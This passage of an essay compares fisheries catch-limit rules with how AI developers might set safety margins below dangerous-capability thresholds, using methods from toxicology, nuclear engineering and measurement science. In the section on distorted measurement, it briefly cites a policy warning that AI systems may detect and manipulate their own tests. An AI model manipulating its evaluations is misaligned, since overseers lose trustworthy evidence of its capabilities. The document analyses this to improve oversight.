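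The fleets did not carry out the advised cut, so it can hardly have caused this improvement. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) reports that the stock is still overfished and that following the doubled advice would reduce catches by 11 per cent. That implies a current catch of about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised. Some of the apparent recovery therefore probably comes from a revised estimate. Even so, managers get a new estimate every year and can adjust their decisions.

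A developer that has misjudged a model on its own servers can also respond by restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it, but cannot undo harm that users have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it cannot withdraw the model either, because people can keep their copies. They can also remove the safeguards.

The cost formula gives a rough idea of how much this should matter. Suppose a missed danger costs 19 times as much as needless safeguards when the developer notices and corrects it within three months. P* is then 5 per cent. If published weights stay dangerous for five years and the harm is proportional to time, the ratio rises twentyfold to 380, and P* falls to 1/381, or 0.26 per cent. Publication also has lasting benefits, such as allowing outside research, and counting those would raise P* again.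 A developer could reduce the problem by first offering a model only through its own servers and publishing the weights after a second round of tests, which would work much like a repeated stock assessment before the irreversible step.

### Premise 6: the measured party does not distort the measurement

Fishing fleets have reasons to distort the data. A crew can land fish without reporting them or throw unwanted fish overboard dead, and the stock assessment then uses a false catch record. Scientists can partly check these records against research vessel surveys.

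AI developers have more control over the evidence than a fleet does. In 2025, Google reported that a Gemini model had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next. They pointed out that food and drug makers are not the only judges of their own products' safety.

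Strict thresholds can give developers more reason not to declare them crossed. According to GovAI, Anthropic thinks its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A fisheries-style rule would create the same incentive, since a low score would save the developer money.

A developer can distort the result without lying. Suppose it runs five equally good tests with independent errors and relies on the lowest score. If each test alone has a P* of 5 per cent, a model exactly at the limit has a 23 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁵). Naming the test in advance would prevent this, but the developer would still choose how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities.

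Unlike fish, models may also distort the measurements taken of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, which could make key evidence suspect. Hiring an independent evaluator would not solve this if the evaluator relied on the same models.

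Outside scrutiny has increased. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor would assess whether the company's controls work, but the accord does not call for anyone outside the company to estimate the limit or the error of the tests, which is what scientific committees do for fisheries councils.

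Anthropic's rules are stricter about who may conduct an outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) barred reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers would see a nearly unredacted risk report and could publish their disagreements. However, the policy required a review only if the report covered a model past the threshold for automated AI research and left out important information. Anthropic or its oversight bodies would judge whether both conditions applied. The premise could hold for AI one day, but only if a separate evaluator had the right to choose the tests.

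### Premise 7: one body sets the total

US councils set one ceiling for each stock, but several governments share north-east Atlantic mackerel. According to *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need*, from MSC, which certifies sustainable fisheries, these governments agree that the total catch should follow the scientific advice but have repeatedly failed to agree how to divide it. Each therefore sets its own quota, and together the quotas exceed the advised total. In 2023 the combined catches exceeded the advice by 35 per cent for mackerel, 33 per cent for herring and 28 per cent for blue whiting.

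Catches above the scientific advice can cancel a buffer. ICES estimates that mackerel catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by 39 per cent on average. If scientists had set the advice 25 per cent below the limit, the catch would have been 0.75 × 1.39 = 1.04 times the limit. ICES (2024) also warned that its target fishing rate for mackerel may not be precautionary when catches exceed the advice, because the simulations used to set the rate assumed that catches would follow the advice. Scientists could allow for the excess by advising 28 per cent less than they otherwise would, but states that noticed might raise their catches to offset the reduction.

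AI developers are in a similar position, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer committing to some safeguards on its own. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The comparison with fishing is imperfect because the harm from fishing depends on the total catch, while the danger from AI depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose five developers each have a model near the limit, and their errors are independent. A developer with a margin has a 5 per cent chance of overshooting the limit, and one without a margin has a 50 per cent chance.

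| Who keeps a margin | Chance that at least one developer overshoots |
|---|---|
| All five | 23% |
| Four of the five | 59% |
| Nobody | 97% |

If the four careful developers became perfect, the chance would fall only from 59 to 50 per cent. If the fifth adopted a margin instead, it would fall to 23 per cent. This supports Anthropic's claim that industry-wide rules matter more than one company's strictness. Margins still help without such rules, because the chance would rise from 59 to 97 per cent if the four careful developers gave up theirs. These figures leave out Anthropic's main worry, which is the harm to safety if a careful company falls behind.

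Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can also lead its rivals to improve their safety practices, partly because other companies take an interest in a practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic for it. He accepts that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing leads others to race, and that the safety standard it encourages them to adopt is still far too low. The November delay is some evidence for Amodei's view, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage before any law required it to, but whether rivals follow will be better evidence.

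Conditional promises can partly solve this problem. Anthropic's April 2026 policy committed the company to match or exceed its competitors' safety, and to delay its own work until it did so, if every competitor with comparably advanced models could show that catastrophic risk was contained. This is like a state promising to keep to its share of a fishing quota if the others do. Such a promise works only if each party can check what the others are doing, and Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information.

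States can also put pressure on a state that sets its own quota. In August 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, of which Russia is a member, capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, although Russia had set itself a quota of 67,548. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that vessels from other member countries may not refuel boats carrying Russian mackerel above the cap, or take fish from them. But it also gives Russia's quota as 22.5 per cent of the total allowed catch, so that total is about 300,000 tonnes, 72 per cent above the scientific advice. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that most of the commission's members had rejected a limit that followed the scientific advice. The other members may therefore find it easier to limit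 one country's catch than their own.

AI has no equivalent of even this commission. The White House accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually include a shared limit. Amodei wants legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Until an institution can bind all the leading developers, each developer's P* describes only its own models.

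### The charge of false precision

A critic could accept all these repairs and still object that the 34-minute action threshold looks more scientific than it is, because the formula calculated it from several guesses. Managers may stop asking where the number came from. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, saying that the science could not support a precise figure.

A developer that doesn't state a P* still accepts some risk, because any working threshold implies a P*, which anyone can find by running the formula backwards, as with the widow rockfish catch. Suppose a developer says only that its models must be "sufficiently far" from danger, but in practice clears models that score up to 80 per cent of the estimated limit. It is then accepting a 27 per cent chance of overshoot if sigma is 0.36, or 38 per cent if sigma is 0.73. If the developer believes the chance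 is really 5 per cent, it would have to justify a total sigma of 0.14, which is less than half the average sampling error in METR's estimates. It may have good grounds for that belief, but it would need to state them.

A stated probability also gives critics something to dispute. ICES based its 2026 mackerel advice on a 50 per cent probability that the stock would be above Blim in 2027. Readers can compare that with the 95 per cent in its usual precautionary standard and ask why it is so much lower, which they could not do if ICES had merely called the advice cautious.

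The objection is stronger when P* is very low, such as 0.1 per cent, because the threshold then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the error distribution's far tail. At 5 or 10 per cent, a poor estimate of sigma still distorts the threshold, but readers can see by how much. A developer could avoid claiming more than it knows by publishing a range. In the eight-hour example, plausible changes to the inputs moved the threshold between about a quarter of an hour and an hour.

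## Other ways of sizing a margin

The catch formula requires a value for sigma, and AI developers rarely have a good one. Toxicologists, nuclear engineers and measurement scientists also keep a margin below a danger point, and some of their methods require less knowledge of the error. Decision theory offers a rule that doesn't use a danger point.

### Dividing by a fixed factor

Toxicologists commonly set the safe daily dose of a chemical in food at one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observable harm in laboratory animals. US regulations apply this factor of 100 to food additives unless evidence justifies another, according to eCFR's *Safety factors to be considered*. The method doesn't require an estimate of error, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

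Lehman and Fitzhugh introduced the factor of 100, and an international committee on food additives adopted it in 1958, according to Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, written for the European Food Safety Authority. Toxicologists only later interpreted it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for differences among people. In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) conclude from this history that the factor was meant to be adequate, not to cover the worst case.

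Chiu and Slob's *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015) compared the factor of 100 with a calculation much like the fisheries one, in which most steps from animals to people have a lognormal error. In one example, the lower estimate of the dose that changes a rat's body weight by 5 per cent was 5.6 milligrams per kilogram a day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.056. To be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of people would have an effect that large, the dose had to be 0.031, which means dividing by about 180. If the uncertainty in the result is roughly lognormal, the conventional dose of 0.056 had about a 13 per cent chance of being too high to meet that 1 per cent limit. The fixed factor therefore implied a P*, but toxicologists could not know its value without estimating the errors.

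Dividing the earlier example's eight-hour limit by 100 gives an action threshold of about five minutes. Even the GPT-4 models of 2023 were only just below that, by METR's revised estimates. At a P* of 5 per cent, a factor of 100 corresponds to a sigma of 2.8, the value in the proposed evidence tiers for expert opinion with few or no test results, and a factor of 10 corresponds to the middle tier.

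Toxicologists also let data replace part of the factor. They split the tenfold factor for animals into 4 for how the body processes a chemical and 2.5 for how the chemical acts on the body. If they have measured one of these for a particular chemical, they use the measurement and keep the default for the other. With good human data, they drop the animal factor entirely. An AI developer could similarly assign one part of a factor to the elicitation gap and another to the step from test to harm, then replace each part once it had measurements.

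A convention can be hard to change once many countries use it. Bennekou and colleagues kept the factor of 100 in October 2026, though they want an international group to re-examine its basis. They also think regulators should look into probabilistic methods.

### Taking the worst of 59 runs

If a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water, the metal cladding around its fuel can overheat. Engineers must show with at least 95 per cent confidence that the cladding has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying below 1,200 °C (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*). The probability allows for uncertain conditions in the accident, such as how well the pumps work, while the confidence level allows for the chance that engineers happened to simulate mostly mild cases.

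They can meet this "95/95" criterion by running a simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and checking the hottest result. Let T be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. The chance that n runs all stay below T is:

**0.95ⁿ**

The chance that every result falls below T is 5.1 per cent for 58 runs and 4.8 per cent for 59. After 59 runs, engineers can therefore be just over 95 per cent confident that the hottest result is at least as high as T. If that result is below 1,200 °C, they can accept that T is too. The argument works whatever the shape of the error distribution. For the same reason, a developer needs 59 failed attempts to show that a model's success rate is below 5 per cent.

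The method is cautious because it uses so little information. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) applied it to a bell curve, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The highest of 59 results averaged 2.31. With 153 runs, engineers can use the fourth-highest result instead, which averaged 1.99. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), written for Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that less efficient methods can be attractive because they add safety margin.

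The result also depends on luck. Pal and Makai (2004) object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the runs can easily give a higher limit. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of doing so, because either set is equally likely to contain the highest result. Engineers therefore have to fix the number of runs beforehand and may not pick the better of two sets.

The choice of 95 per cent is based more on custom than on any weighing of harm. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepted that probability in its guidance mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice.

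An AI developer could test a model with 59 setups, drawn at random from those that attackers might plausibly use, and require the highest score to be below the limit. This would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of such setups stay below it. But the remaining 5 per cent may be those of the most skilled attackers. Covering 99.9 per cent of setups with the same confidence would take 2,995 tests. Nobody has a list of attackers' setups to draw from, and a sample of weak ones would give false reassurance. The NRC deals with a similar problem by asking engineers to compare their simulations with experiments at several scales, because test facilities are usually much smaller than reactors.

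### Guard bands

Inspectors who check products against a legal or technical limit often accept only those that measure better than the limit by some margin, called a guard band. The main international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2012), written by a joint committee of measurement bodies and also published by ISO/IEC (2012). It describes a balance between the consumer's risk, that inspectors accept a bad item, and the producer's risk, that they reject a good one.

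This is the closest relative of the fisheries rule. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation u, the acceptance limit is:

**Acceptance limit = limit + z × u**

This is the catch formula without the logarithms, and z is again −1.645 for a P* of 5 per cent. In the invented novice trial, where the limit is 40 per cent, it gives an acceptance limit of 32 per cent, close to the 33 per cent from the logarithmic version.

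Guard bands also account explicitly for the producer's risk. A model whose true score is 30 per cent is safe by this standard, but it has about a one-in-three chance of scoring above 32 per cent and triggering needless safeguards. Without a guard band, the chance would be under 2 per cent. If the developer recruits 400 novices instead of 100, the acceptance limit rises to 36 per cent and the chance of a needless trigger falls below 1 per cent. The chance of clearing a model whose true score is exactly at the safety limit is 5 per cent with either number of novices. Once P* is fixed, the developer gets much of the benefit of a better test, so it has a reason to pay for one.

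A guard band can also protect the producer. In an example from LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, the legal limit for a substance is 2 nanograms per gram, and a laboratory may reject a sample only if it is 95 per cent sure that the limit has been exceeded. If errors are assumed to be lognormal, the reading must be above 3.6, so a sample that measures 3.3 passes. If they are assumed to be normal, the cut-off is about 3.2, and the same sample could fail. Amazon's rule for "material uplift" also puts the burden of proof on showing that the limit has been exceeded. A developer that adopts a guard band has to state whom it protects.

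ISO/IEC also distinguish between assurance about a single item and average assurance over many. With the same guard band, the average assurance about items that pass falls as more of the items tested are near the limit. Suppose a developer tests 100 models with a P* of 5 per cent. If ten are exactly at the limit and the rest are far below it, about 0.6 per cent of the models it clears will be at the limit. If fifty are at the limit, the figure is nearly 5 per cent.

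### Choosing the least expected harm

A developer could instead list its possible actions, estimate what each would cost if the model were safe and if it were dangerous, and choose the one with the lowest average cost. The cost-ratio formula for P* is this method with only two actions. The table adds a third action, using invented costs and assuming a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

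| Action | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it as it is | None | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Release it with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Hold it back | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Safeguards are the best choice here. The developer did not need to set a threshold to find this, but the costs imply two. Releasing the model as it is is best only if the chance of danger is below 1.1 per cent, and withholding it is best only if the chance is above 90 per cent.

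The advantage of this rule is that the developer has to compare the costs of caution with the benefits. Chiu and Slob complain that a fixed factor doesn't let regulators do this when reducing people's exposure to a chemical is expensive. The disadvantage is that the answer depends on the estimate of harm, which is very uncertain for AI. If the harm were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, holding the model back would be the best choice.

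The average also depends heavily on the worst cases. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, so expected harm is 1.3 times the median when σ is 0.7 and 50 times the median when σ is 2.8. In the second case, almost all of the expected harm comes from outcomes that nobody has data on. A developer could change the decision by trimming those outcomes slightly, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a crossed threshold.

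### Trying out a rule on simulated models

Fisheries scientists test a control rule on simulated stocks before managers rely on it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) took a step toward doing the same for AI in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and order tests by the severity of what they can detect. In their setup, a test can miss a danger that the model has, but it never reports one that the model lacks. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but not too high.

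How far too low depends on the sensitivity of the tests, the rate r at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If the true level is y and r is constant, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d is:

**exp(−r × d)**

The average shortfall is then about 1/r when y is well above the bottom of the scale. In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and models rise by one level per time step. The results imply sensitivities of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weak ones.

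| Tests | Average lag before detection, if it happens | Chance of missing the crossing altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Good at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Good up to level 6, very poor above it | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, very poor above it | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The lag in the last row is shorter only because many crossings that weak tests would have caught late now go undetected and drop out of the average. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the level where testing deteriorates, the chance of a miss rose above 80 per cent even for the developer with good tests. METR's time horizons have a similar weakness for the most capable models.

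They also found that lowering the threshold makes a miss much less likely. Their formula gives the size of buffer needed for a chosen chance P* that nothing has triggered by the time a model reaches the limit:

**Buffer = −ln(P\*) / r**

For a P* of 5 per cent, the buffer is 1.5 levels with good tests and 6 with weak ones, which is impossible because there are only five levels below the limit. Even a P* of 50 per cent requires a buffer of 0.35 levels with good tests and 1.4 with weak ones. Unlike the catch formula, this model treats every error as an underestimate, so a developer that waits for a detection at the limit always acts at or after the moment of crossing.

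Other simulations in the paper compare ways to spend a testing budget. If evaluators test only near their current estimate of the frontier, the underestimate grows over time. If they test only around the danger threshold, they may see no trend toward it and be unprepared when a model reaches it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two. In another simulation, competition erodes spending on new tests. Early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, but then models outgrow them and the error rises suddenly, just past the threshold in their example, so a good record up to that point would be misleading.

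These numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Their model covers only detection, leaving out the harm from a dangerous model and the effects of a developer's response.

A full simulation in the fisheries manner would add the decision and its consequences:

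1. Simulate a series of models whose true capabilities grow at an uncertain rate, sometimes in jumps.
2. Generate test scores with scatter, an elicitation gap that changes over time, and errors that carry over from one model to the next.
3. Apply the rule, using only the scores available at that point.
4. Let safeguards take time to build, and let competitors respond to any delay.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often models pass the limit without safeguards, for how long, and how often safeguards were needless.

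Even a hand calculation can show that a rule is weak. The 34-minute threshold for an eight-hour limit assumed that capabilities double every four months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the threshold and then improves for six months before the next test. If capabilities double every two months, the chance that this model overshoots the limit rises from 5 to 41 per cent. If the test also understates the horizon by twice as much as the developer assumed, the chance is 77 per cent. A simulation would show how often such cases arise, but only for errors that its designers thought to include.

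Developers could also test how different rules would have performed on past models. Suppose the limit had been a time horizon of 110 minutes. METR's first estimate for o3 was 94 minutes, so a rule with no buffer would have cleared it, but the revised estimate is 121. With a sigma of 0.36 and a P* of 5 per cent, the action threshold would have been 61 minutes. That rule would have triggered for o3, but also for Claude Opus 4, whose revised estimate of 101 minutes is below the limit. Two models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the revised estimates are themselves uncertain, but a longer record would let developers compare rules by their misses and false alarms.

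### Matching the method to the evidence

The fisheries rule and guard bands make the best use of the data when evaluators have measured a capability repeatedly and can state a limit on the same scale. The closest AI example is time horizons of a few hours. The logarithmic version suits errors that grow in proportion to the score, and the plain version suits errors that stay at roughly the same number of points.

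For a poorly measured capability, the choice of method depends on how easily the test can be repeated. A developer that can automate a test but does not know the shape of its errors can run it many times and use the worst result, as nuclear engineers do. It cannot repeat a laboratory trial that takes months and 150 people in this way. A fixed factor is more practical there, if the developer divides it into parts that later measurements can replace. The factor should be provisional, because there is no record of past AI cases to show whether 10 or 100 is adequate.

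Biological weapons have no agreed scale, so there is no limit to divide by 10 or put a guard band around. Analysts can still compare expected harms using experts' ranges for the chance and cost of a disaster, and this can sometimes settle a decision even when the experts' estimates differ. With the costs in the table, an expert who puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 50 per cent should both choose safeguards. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, both would still want at least safeguards, but the expert who puts the chance at 50 per cent would hold the model back.
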